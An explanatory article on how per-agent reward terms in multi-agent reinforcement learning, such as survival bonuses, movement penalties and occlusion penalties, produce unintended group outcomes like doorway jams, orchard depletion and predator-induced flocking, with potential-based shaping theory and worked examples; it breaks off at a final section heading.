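# Individual reward shaping and unintended group outcomes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

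## Per-agent reward terms, learning agents and group outcomes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs or robots learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A designer assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each moment, and a learning algorithm adjusts each learner to increase its total reward. Designers often give every learner its own reward and add small bonuses and penalties to it, such as a bonus for staying alive or a penalty for each move. These additions speed up learning, but they can also lead to unintended herding, jams, idleness or crowding in the group.

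Sprague, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *SOCIALGYM 2.0*, trained simulated robots that each earned 100 points for reaching a target, lost 1 point for every step spent anywhere else, and lost 10 for a collision. The robots also received a reward for progress toward the target. If several robots with these rewards start on either side of a narrow door, each with a target on the far side, two can meet in the doorway and block each other. The robots queuing behind them fill the space that either would need to back out. A robot that does back out loses points for the extra steps and gets no reward for letting the others through. The door can therefore stay blocked for a long time while every robot loses points. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, saw trained robots stall like this in front of a simulated doorway,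 each giving way to the others.

The jam at the door is a group-level outcome, a pattern that can be described only for the group, so a designer who tests the robots one at a time will never see it. Many other reward failures are visible in a single agent. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, imagine warehouse robots that repeatedly pick up and drop the same screw because each pick-up earns points, a fault that an observer could catch by watching one robot.

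### Agents, returns and Markov games

An agent here is a learner that observes part of its surroundings, acts, and changes over time so as to raise its own total reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The total that it learns to raise is the return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 0, the less future rewards count. With discounting, a small penalty on every step can outweigh a large reward at the end. If a robot loses 1 point on each of 100 steps and then receives 100 points for reaching its target, with γ = 0.99 the final reward is worth about 37 points at the start and the penalties total about 63. The robot's return is therefore roughly −27, which is still better than the −100 it would get by standing still forever.

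The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, define it by the number of agents N, the environment's possible states, the actions open to each agent, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i. Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and a is the joint action, which lists every agent's action at that step. T gives the probability of each next state. Because T and Rᵢ both depend on the joint action, a robot can make the same move from the same spot and reach its target one time but collide the next, only because another robot moved differently.

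### What goes into one agent's reward

A per-agent reward typically starts with a payment for the task and adds weighted terms:

rᵢ = taskᵢ + α·aliveᵢ − β·movedᵢ − δ·blockedᵢ

The term aliveᵢ is 1 on each step that agent i is in play and 0 afterwards, so α is a survival bonus. The term movedᵢ is the distance the agent covered, so β sets a movement penalty. The term blockedᵢ is the share of the agent's field of view that other agents hide, so δ sets an occlusion penalty. The designer picks the three weights, often after much trial and error. Abboud and Gal (2026) write the general form more compactly in *ARMS* as R′ = R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the shaping terms the designer has added to guide learning.

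Each of the three example terms applies to only one agent, even when other agents help cause it. The occlusion penalty, for example, applies to the agent whose view is blocked, not to the agent blocking it.

Published rewards follow the same pattern, with different values. In *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each of two agents looking for an object loses 0.02 per step, gains a reward equal to the distance it has moved closer to the target, and earns 20 for stopping close enough to it. The learning algorithm receives the sum of both agents' rewards, so the penalties total 0.04 per step. The robots in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024) lose 0.3 for every move and for every wait away from their targets, so the penalty is for time rather than movement. *MAexp* (2024) penalizes exploring robots for scanning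 the same ground as their teammates. Some terms reward a blocked view instead of penalizing it. In *Learning Multi-Agent Loco-Manipulation for Long-Horizon Quadrupedal Pushing* (2024), four-legged robots pushing large objects earn a bonus for touching the object where it hides the goal from them, since that is the side to push from.

Designers add per-agent reward terms because the task reward comes too rarely to learn from. A learner starts out acting more or less at random, and it cannot improve until some action has made a difference to its reward. A reward for success alone is easy to write down, as Abboud and Gal point out, but it gives the learner little information. Success is even rarer when a whole team has to succeed together. If each of four robots reaches its target by chance in one practice run out of ten, independently of the others, all four succeed together in one run out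 of ten thousand. Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, face this problem with drones in mazes. They give the team bonus only when all the drones are near the goal at the same time, and they add individual terms for each drone. They note that even a frequent reward, such as one for getting closer to the goal, gives no useful signal while a drone has to take a detour through a corridor.

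However, F also changes the sum that the agent maximises, so it can change the behaviour the agent learns unless F has a form known as potential-based shaping.

### How several agents learn side by side

In the simplest method, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Researchers call these agents independent learners. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as "surprisingly strong baselines", especially where the agents have symmetric roles.

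A designer can also train a single policy for all the agents, a technique known as parameter sharing. One network learns from every agent's experience, and each agent runs a copy. This makes training more efficient but requires agents of the same kind. If two identical robots face each other across a doorway, they have the same view, so a deterministic network picks the same action for both, and they both advance or both wait. A common remedy is to include each agent's index number in its observations, so that the network can learn to treat robot 1 and robot 2 differently. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as part of the standard technique.

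Central training with separate execution lies between full independence and full central control. During training, a critic (a second network that estimates the expected return from a situation) may use information from all the agents. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Su and Aouf's critic uses the sensor readings of every drone, while each drone flies on 33 numbers of its own and a short history of them. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, found that learned policies, particularly those from this kind of training, outperformed fixed traffic rules in complex, congested layouts. Where the robots had ample space, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing.

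None of these methods by itself changes an agent's reward function. A critic that takes the state of the whole room as input estimates a robot's return more accurately, but it does not add the other robots' losses to that return.

All of them also face an environment that changes as the others learn. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other should learn to play paper. Once the first player has learned to answer paper with scissors, paper becomes a losing choice, although the game's rules and rewards have not changed. Similarly, a robot at the doorway may learn to wait because the others push ahead, but a few thousand practice runs later the others may have learned to wait too. The effect is strongest for independent learners, which have no information about one another's policies, and central training reduces it.

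### Individual incentives and the group's result

The group objective, W, measures the group result that the designer cares about. In the doorway example, W might be the number of robots that get through per minute, which is not part of any robot's reward.

Maisonhaute and colleagues give an example of how individual rewards can work against the group. Two agents collect scattered resources and lose points for every step until they have collected everything. If they share a common reward, the best plan is to divide the field and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for what it collects, an agent may do better by first taking the resources near the other agent and leaving those near itself for later, even though the job then takes longer. In a related experiment, the researchers ran four reward schemes in an otherwise identical simulation, and the total the group earned differed substantially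 between schemes.

Four terms from economics and game theory help describe what has gone wrong in such cases. One of them, W, is already defined here, and the other three each need an example.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Suppose two cars meet where only one can pass. It is an equilibrium for one to go and the other to yield, whichever car goes, because the yielding car would crash if it went and the other would bring both to a halt if it yielded. If both yield, that is not an equilibrium, since either car could gain by going. A jam among robots may therefore come from learning that has failed to settle on an equilibrium, and not only from bad incentives.

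In a social dilemma, agents who each make their own best choice all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1.

An externality is an effect of an agent's action on others that is not included in the agent's own reward. A robot that parks in a corridor and holds up three others imposes an externality on them. Under the reward in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, the robot would lose 1 point for each robot it blocks, so its own reward would include this effect.

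Designers state the goal W for the group but give rewards to individuals. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) stress that translating one into the other is fragile. Even small errors in the reward can produce equilibria that the designer did not intend, as agents exploit the proxy, the measurable stand-in for the real goal. People often describe such cases as examples of Goodhart's law.

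### Measuring a group: the commons game

Much of the vocabulary for group outcomes comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), in which independent learners collect apples in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and once the agents have stripped a patch, nothing grows there again until the next run. The agent that picks an apple keeps all of it, but every agent shares the loss of future growth. Suppose that 12 agents share the orchard and that picking one more apple now means six fewer apples for the group later. The picker gains one apple and bears a twelfth of the loss, or half an apple, so it picks, even though the group as a whole ends up with five fewer apples.

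Perolat and colleagues saw no single number that could track such a group, and they introduced four:

- Efficiency is the reward that all agents together collect per time step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's total. Two agents with 5 apples each score 1, and two with 9 and 1 score 0.6.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In a run of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest scores about 500, and a steady harvest that strips the orchard by the halfway point scores about 250.
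- Peace counts the agents that are free to act at an average step. Agents in this game can hit one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps, and each removal lowers the score. Caftory and colleagues divide by the number of agents, which turns peace into a proportion.

The four measures can move in different directions, which matters when judging an unplanned outcome. A lone agent in the orchard learned to harvest sustainably, but agents in a group became so good at finding apples that after about 900 practice runs they stripped the orchard every time. At the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected at the start, when they moved at random. The harvest recovered from about run 1,500. The agents had learned to use the beam on one another, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful, although hitting someone earned no reward. Some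 agents were now always out of the game, so fewer were picking and the trees had time to regrow. Peace fell, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

An unintended outcome is therefore not necessarily harmful. The agents received no reward for reducing their own numbers, but doing so improved the group's results on two of the four measures. Whether the behaviour was good overall depends on what the designer includes in W. Inequality rose on maps where walls made it easier for some agents to shut others out, so a designer who cares most about equal shares could call the same behaviour a failure.

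## When an added reward term changes what agents learn to do

A shaping term can speed up learning of the behaviour that the task reward already favours, but it can also make a different behaviour earn more reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small extra reward for progress towards it. As Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

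Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to a common cause and proved which shaping terms avoid it. They give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. On each step from s to s′ the agent receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its task reward. Riding toward the goal raises the potential and earns the agent something, while riding away costs it about as much. With a term of this form, a single agent's optimal policies are exactly the ones it had under the task reward alone.

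### Summing the terms along a path

The proof consists of adding up what the agent receives. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps only the two ends of the path are left:

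γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent started, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. For example, an agent that circles forever gets the same shaping total as one that rides straight to the goal.

In a run that ends, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent finished, and therefore on its behaviour. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for taking the first exit and 100 + 10γ for taking the second. It therefore prefers the first exit, which has no reward of its own, whenever γ is above about 0.1,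 and nearly every value that designers use is above that. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, including a state where a time limit cuts the run off.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any shaping term on transitions that lacks this form, there is some environment in which the term makes a worse policy look optimal. A small enough penalty may still leave the best policy unchanged in a given task, but the designer has to check that task, because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

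### The death penalty inside a survival bonus

Suppose that an agent receives a bonus b on every step that it stays alive and nothing from the step of its death onwards. To see whether the bonus is potential-based, look for a potential that would produce it. Since the bonus is the same on every step, a constant potential c for all living states should do:

γc − c = b, so c = −b/(1−γ)

Death ends the agent's run, so the potential at death has to be zero. The formula then requires a reward of γ·0 − c = b/(1−γ) on the step when the agent dies. The bonus would therefore be neutral only if a dying agent received, all at once, the discounted value of the bonuses it would have collected by living forever.

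Designers who add a survival bonus normally leave this payment out, and leaving it out has the same effect as a fine. An agent that dies at step T has collected

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b/(1−γ) − γᵀ·b/(1−γ)

The first part is a constant that every policy receives. The second is a penalty of b/(1−γ), applied at death. For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 10, a hundred times the bonus. The penalty depends on γ, which designers often adjust for unrelated reasons. The same bonus implies a penalty of 1 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999. A time limit reduces the penalty, so at γ = 0.99 an agent that dies 50 steps before the run would have ended loses only about 4.

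The same calculation applies to any event that removes an agent from play. If a robot leaves play when it reaches its target, and the target is worth 5 points, then the robot earns 5 points by finishing but gives up 10 points of future bonuses. Its best policy is never to reach the target. A fixed penalty on every step has the opposite effect and rewards whatever stops the penalty. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of one point per step is equivalent to a hidden reward of 100 points for leaving play.

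A designer may want a death penalty, but few people work out the formula that determines its size, and it penalises each agent only for its own death. An agent can avoid the penalty by finding safety or by leaving a neighbour to face the danger. The next section covers experiments on how groups of agents with survival rewards behave.

### Movement charges and blocked views

The sum along a path also gives a quick test of whether other terms are potential-based. A potential-based term must have the same discounted total on any two paths with the same start state, end state and number of steps.

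A movement penalty cannot be written as potential-based shaping. Suppose two robots start in the same cell, and one stands still for two steps while the other moves one cell forward and then back. Potential-based shaping would give both the same total because they start and end in the same place, but the movement penalty is zero for the first robot and β + γβ for the second, so no choice of Φ can reproduce it. With a penalty on an action's effort, the mismatch appears after a single step, because a robot pushing against a wall and a robot waiting beside it make the same transition but receive different penalties. Such penalties can therefore outweigh the task reward. If an errand earns 8 points and the trip incurs a penalty of 10, the best policy is to stay at home.

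Agents that are charged for moving may still converge to a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a class of games in which independent learners do so by following the gradient of their own return. The class includes games where all agents share one reward and each has an extra term that depends only on the state and its own action, as a movement charge typically does. However, the equilibrium they reach in the game with the charge may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

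The penalty for a blocked view also fails in its usual form, which subtracts δ·blockedᵢ from the reward on every step. It seems more promising because it depends only on where agents stand, not on what they do, but an agent that steps into a crowd and out again is still penalized for the time inside, while an agent that waits in the open for the same two steps is not.

A designer can turn the penalty into a potential by setting Φ(s) = −δ·blockedᵢ(s). The agent then loses reward when its view gets worse and gains reward when its view clears. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, moving from an open spot to one where half the view is hidden gives a reward of −0.495. Each further step there gives 0.005, and over an endless stay the discounted sum of these gains is 0.495, which cancels the initial loss. An agent that stays in the crowd forever therefore gets the same discounted total from this term as one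 that never goes near it.

So the neutral version can help agents discover that a clear view is useful when the task already rewards seeing well. If the task does not, it gives them no lasting reason to keep apart, which is what many designers want from an occlusion penalty. Designers have used potentials to help agents learn spacing. In simulated robot football, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested one that encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from their teammates.

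### Shaping with several agents

With several agents there is usually no single optimal policy to preserve, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Their proof uses the same sum. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts an agent's return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so it does not change whether the agent can gain by switching policies. This holds for every agent, however many of them receive shaping.

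Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, reached this result independently. They allow each agent its own potential Φᵢ and add the converse, that a term of any other form changes the equilibria of some game. Each potential may depend on the other agents' positions, which are part of the state, but not on the actions they choose, a condition that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls essential.

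A game can have several equilibria, though, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents earn 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. Playing safe and each way of matching are equilibria. Mismatching is not, since the first agent could have played safe. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the return for each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step.

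The agents ended up matching 72% of the time without shaping and 100% of the time with a potential that rose toward the matching outcome. When the researchers instead put the highest potential on the mismatch, the agents did not learn to mismatch, as the theorem requires, but they did not learn to match either. All of them settled for the safe payoff of 9. They converged after about 10,000 practice runs, compared with 29,000 for the agents without shaping, so fast convergence did not indicate a good result.

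Finally, Devlin and Kudenko tried bonuses that were not potential-based: 5 for entering the starting state, 10 for the risky branch and 30 for the mismatch. These agents did learn to mismatch, and lost 10 points of real reward every time. With the bonus, a mismatch earned them 30 − 10 = 20 on the last step, while a match earned only 10.

The condition on final states also matters here. Grześ ended the same game as soon as the agents reached an outcome, and gave the mismatch a large potential M and every other state a potential of zero. With M = 30 and no discounting, the agents get 20 for a mismatch, 10 for a match and 9 for playing safe, so mismatching becomes an equilibrium even though the added term is potential-based. Devlin and Kudenko's proof assumes that runs never end, but most practical training uses runs that do.

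A result for single agents helps explain how a shaping term that cancels out can still affect what a group learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose estimates start at Φ(s) instead of zero. Devlin and Kudenko extended the equivalence to several learners. Shaping of this kind therefore works like a first guess. A lone learner corrects a bad guess with time and loses only some speed. In a group, agents learn from each other's early behaviour, so by the time one corrects its guess, the others may have adapted to the behaviour that guess produced.

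### A stag hunt on five cells

The stag hunt is the usual model for a choice between a good equilibrium and a safe one. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. For a small grid version, take a row of five cells with the stag at the left end and hares at the right end. Both hunters start in the middle, choose a direction and keep going for two steps. Their rewards, with the row hunter's first, are:

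| | Other hunter goes left (stag) | Other hunter goes right (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes left (stag)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Goes right (hare)** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters going left is an equilibrium, and so is both going right. If the other hunter goes left with probability p, a hunter earns 4p on average by going left for the stag and 3 by going right, so going left is better only when p is above 3/4.

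Untrained hunters pick a direction at random, so p = 1/2. Going left for the stag then brings 2 on average, which is less than the hares bring, so each hunter starts to favour the hares. A hunter who goes left is then even less likely to find a partner there, and soon both go right every time and earn 3 each instead of 4.

Suppose each hunter has a potential of 8 in the cell between the start and the stag and zero everywhere else, with no discounting. A hunter that goes left receives +8 on its first step and −8 on its second, and a hunter that goes right receives nothing extra. The +8 and −8 cancel, so the rewards in the table don't change. But a Q-learner receives the +8 immediately and needs more experience before its estimate for the first step reflects the −8. Until then, going left looks much better than it is, and both hunters do it more often. If each is going left more than three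 times in four when the estimates come to reflect the −8, the stag is worth more than the hares, and the hunters keep going left after the effect of the shaping has gone. The same potential on the other side of the start would push them toward the hares.

A movement penalty can change the payoff table itself. Suppose the stag were two cells farther from the start than the hares, and each cell moved carried a penalty of 0.6. The longer trip would reduce a hunter's reward by 1.2, while the stag is worth only 1 more than a hare. A hunter would then do better with the hares even if it were certain its partner would hunt the stag, so the stag equilibrium would no longer exist and further training could not restore it.

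Giving each hunter the sum of both rewards also changes the table, this time in the group's favour. Two stag hunters would get 8 each, two hare hunters 6 each, and a mixed pair 3 each. Hunting the stag is now the better choice whenever p is above 3/8, so hunters that start by choosing at random drift toward the stag. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) found that shared rewards also widened the range of starting points that lead to cooperation in larger games, sometimes even when only one agent's reward included its partner's.

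*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) studied a two-player stag hunt in which agents receive 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter receives 3 and the stag hunter takes a loss. When that loss is 10, hunting the stag has the higher expected reward only if the partner hunts it with a probability above 11/12. Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method rarely found the stag equilibrium, and they found it less often as the loss grew.

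The learning algorithm also affects what agents learn to do. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two learning rules on identical rewards in a two-stage stag hunt. In theory, one rule leads agents to hunt hares, and the other, designed to seek outcomes that are better for everyone, leads them to hunt the stag. Over 100 trials, agents using the first rule did settle on hares. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), changing a single setting for how strongly agents avoid risk moved the team's return between about 60 and about 20. The cautious agents had lower returns but kept more of them when a partner behaved erratically. If a group's behavior changes after a designer adds a shaping term, the cause may therefore be some other change in the training set-up, unless the designer held everything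 else fixed.

### Limits of the guarantee

Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria along with good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium under any potential. Likewise, agents with an incentive to strip an orchard will still have that incentive after shaping. Only a term that isn't potential-based can remove it, so using such a term is not a mistake in itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which each prisoner receives the sum of both rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

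The theorem also does not cover whether agents converge or what they do before they converge. Abboud and Gal based their automatic shaping method on a proof that, under certain conditions, it preserves each agent's best responses and therefore the equilibria. In their path-finding experiments, some agents still began to oscillate. The agents explored too little, and the shaping model learned from their repetitive runs and then rewarded the same behaviour. More exploration reduced the oscillation. For robots that keep learning in a real warehouse, behaviour during learning can matter as much as the final policy.

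Neural networks add some complications. Adding a constant to every potential should make no difference in theory, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which it measurably changed how well shaping worked. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training. The terms still cancel as long as each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma points out that if the software updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

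For groups of agents, Bahrpeyma's survey concludes that carefully constructed potentials can preserve equilibria, but that arbitrary reward terms for individual agents may change their strategic incentives, encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions. It also warns that a shaped group may seem to learn faster when the added term has actually made the game easier. These warnings come from theory, and the survey does not measure how often the problems occur.

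Urgun and Gungor (2026) observe in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* that shaping in practice consists mainly of bonuses for particular events, which carry no such guarantee. They trained two simulated cooks on opposite sides of a counter, so that one had to pass ingredients across for the other to put in the pot. The pair did not learn to cooperate when the bonuses went only to the cook who performed the rewarded action, but they did when the researchers split the same bonuses equally between them.

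## Survival rewards and the formation of groups

Agents rewarded only for their own survival can form herds, flocks or rotating swirls, although no term in their reward refers to a neighbour. Neighbours affect the reward through the environment. A predator that chases one agent leaves the others alone for the moment, so each agent's chance of survival depends on where the others are. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequences of this for animals in *Geometry for the Selfish Herd* (1971).

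### The selfish herd

Hamilton gave each animal a domain of danger, which contains every point that is closer to that animal than to any other. Zhou, Algar and Stemler (2024), in *A selfish herd with a target*, define the domain of animal i, at position rᵢ, as

Aᵢ = {x : ‖x − rᵢ‖ ≤ ‖x − rⱼ‖ for every other animal j}

An animal's Voronoi cell is the ground closer to it than to any other animal. The cell's size measures the animal's risk under two assumptions in *Estimating individual exposure to predation risk in group-living baboons, Papio anubis*: the animals have not noticed the predator, which may appear anywhere, and it attacks the closest animal. If the predator is equally likely to appear at any point, an animal's share of the ground equals its share of the risk.

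In the simplest case, the animals stand along a line, such as five animals at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres on a 100-metre path. Each domain reaches halfway to the neighbour on either side, or to the end of the path, so every animal has a domain of 20 metres and a 20% chance of being the victim. An animal between two others cannot lower its risk by moving within its gap, because its domain is always half the distance between those two neighbours. It has to move into a narrower gap.

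The table shows each animal's risk as two of them do this.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A moves from 10 m to 40 m, between B and C | 10% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| B moves from 30 m to 45 m, between A and C | 42.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 20% | 20% |

A halves its risk by moving between two others, but this leaves B on the edge of the group, with everything behind it in its domain. B then makes the same kind of move, and A ends up on the edge with more than twice the risk it started with, so it has a reason to move again. If all five eventually crowd together in the middle of the path, the two on the outside each face a risk of nearly 50%, and the three between them face almost none.

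Every row of the table adds up to 100%, because the predator takes one animal wherever it appears. Each move only shifts risk from one animal to another, so it imposes an externality. The herd forms because every animal makes its own best move, yet the group is no safer than when it was spread out. If walking also used energy, the average animal would be worse off.

Herding is harder to explain in two dimensions. According to *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds*, approaching the nearest neighbour, as Hamilton suggested, is not enough to form large groups, and models that do form them use more complicated movement rules. Real predators also do not always attack the edge of a group. In *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk and survival*, schooling fish near the centre were at greater risk. However, fish with larger domains of danger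 were more likely to be targeted, so having others close by still reduced a fish's risk.

### Learning to flock

Reinforcement learning can test whether agents learn to herd without being given any movement rules. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) trained ten simulated fish to avoid one predator. A fish earned 1 point for each step it survived and lost 1,000 when the predator touched it. Because runs lasted up to 10,000 steps, a fish that died could also miss out on thousands of points it would have earned by surviving.

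The researchers programmed the predator by hand. When several fish were within a certain distance, it picked one at random and chased it for a while. Otherwise it headed for the closest fish. A fish near others therefore had a good chance of not being the one chased. The predator normally swam at the same speed as the fish, but it had occasional bursts of speed so that a fish could not swim away from it forever. The arena had no walls, and a fish that left on the right came back in on the left. Each fish controlled only its direction and saw only the predator and its nearest neighbours. One fish learned at a time, and after each run the researchers copied its policy to the other nine.

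In tests, the fish started at random positions and formed a swarm within about 40 steps. Their clusters were similar in size to those of Boids, a 1987 flocking program in which each agent follows explicit rules for matching its neighbours' direction, staying near them and keeping a minimum distance. The learned groups were less well aligned. To check that the fish were not just fleeing in the same direction, Hahn and colleagues pinned the predator in one place. The fish still gathered, as far from it as possible, and circled around one another.

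Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, replaced the scripted predator with three that learned alongside ten prey. When a predator touched a prey, the prey lost 1 point and the predator gained 1. Captured prey stayed in play, so this design had no hidden death penalty, but it did have small penalties for accelerating and turning. A prey that turned at the maximum rate for 20 steps lost as many points as it would from one capture.

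The researchers measured flocking in two ways over 2,000 training runs. The average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour fell from 22% to about 19% of the longest possible distance in the arena. Alignment with that neighbour, on a scale where random headings give about 0.64, rose from 0.65 to 0.82. These figures are averages over whole runs, including the time before flocks formed. Once flocks had formed, the distance was about 15% and the alignment about 0.96.

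When the researchers trained prey without predators, neither measure changed, so the movement penalties alone did not cause the flocking. Flocking developed somewhat more slowly with one predator than with three. Flocking was weaker when prey could see only a third of the way across the arena, with an average distance of 20.5% and an alignment of 0.75.

Li and colleagues also trained prey in an arena with walls, this time against predators programmed to head straight for the nearest prey. The prey flocked much as before and gathered along the walls. When the researchers added a penalty of 0.1 for each prey that touched a wall, a tenth of the penalty for being captured, the prey circled in a swirl instead. A designer might add such a penalty just to keep robots from scraping the walls.

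### Gathering on the boundary between predators

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated how a policy trained on the same capture rewards, movement penalties and wall penalty produces a group. To see what the prey had learned, they placed an imaginary prey at one point in the arena, worked out what it would observe there, fed this to the trained network and recorded how sharply the prey would turn. They repeated this at every point to map the policy. The real agents could not see the imaginary prey, so it did not disturb them.

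The map showed a sharp break along the boundary between the predators' zones. A predator's zone contains every point that is closer to it than to any other predator. These zones are Voronoi cells, like Hamilton's domains of danger, but with a predator at the centre of each instead of a prey. The prey converged on the boundary as follows:

1. A prey steers mainly by the position of the nearest predator, which had more influence on its turning than anything else it observed.
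2. It turns away from that predator and so approaches the edge of the predator's zone.
3. If it crosses the edge, a different predator is now the nearest. The prey turns away from that one, which takes it back to the boundary.
4. Prey in the neighbouring zone do the same from the other side, so they all collect along the same line.

Suppose a corridor has one predator at 0 metres and another at 10. A prey at 2 metres flees right and a prey at 8 metres flees left, so both end up near 5 metres. They gather only because they are avoiding the same predators, and each would go there even if it were alone.

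To test this, Mi and colleagues held the predators still, let them hunt for 50 steps and then held them still again. The prey followed the boundary as it moved and settled back on it afterwards. Their distance from it was about half that of agents following three standard flocking models. The faster the predators were relative to the prey, the further the prey strayed from it and the longer they took to return.

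The same mechanism probably explains where the fish in the 2019 experiment gathered. In an arena that wraps around, a fish that swims far enough from a single predator starts to approach it from the other side. Hahn and colleagues saw the fish form lines where this happened and circulate there until the predator moved toward them. On an endless plane, there would be no such line, and prey fleeing a lone predator would scatter.

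Mi and colleagues then retrained the prey with parts of their observations hidden. Prey that could not see which way their neighbours were facing still grouped and aligned, so they did not need to copy one another's headings. When relative positions were hidden, the coordination disappeared. Mi and colleagues do not specify whether these were the positions of the predators, the neighbours or both. Prey that cannot locate a predator cannot steer away from it, so the experiment does not settle whether prey also respond to where their neighbours are. In another test, the researchers fixed the prey's forward acceleration at its maximum, and the prey still formed compact groups by steering alone.

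Both teams also tested prey that had trained with predators in an environment without them. The prey still aligned, which Li and colleagues took as evidence of real flocking and not just of fleeing in the same direction. In Mi and colleagues' test, however, the prey no longer drew closer together, as one would expect if the predators' positions had caused them to gather.

Both teams fill the empty places in an agent's observation with zeros, but a relative position of zero also describes a predator at the prey's own position. In this test, the policy may therefore have been reacting to a predator that close rather than to an arena without predators.

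To study the swirl, Mi and colleagues deliberately gave every prey in a walled arena this reading, a position of zero for the nearest predator, so that no direction led away from the predator. The prey still circled steadily. The critic's estimate of their future reward fell towards the walls, which suggests that the wall penalty produced the circling.

### Whether the group gains, and who bears the risk

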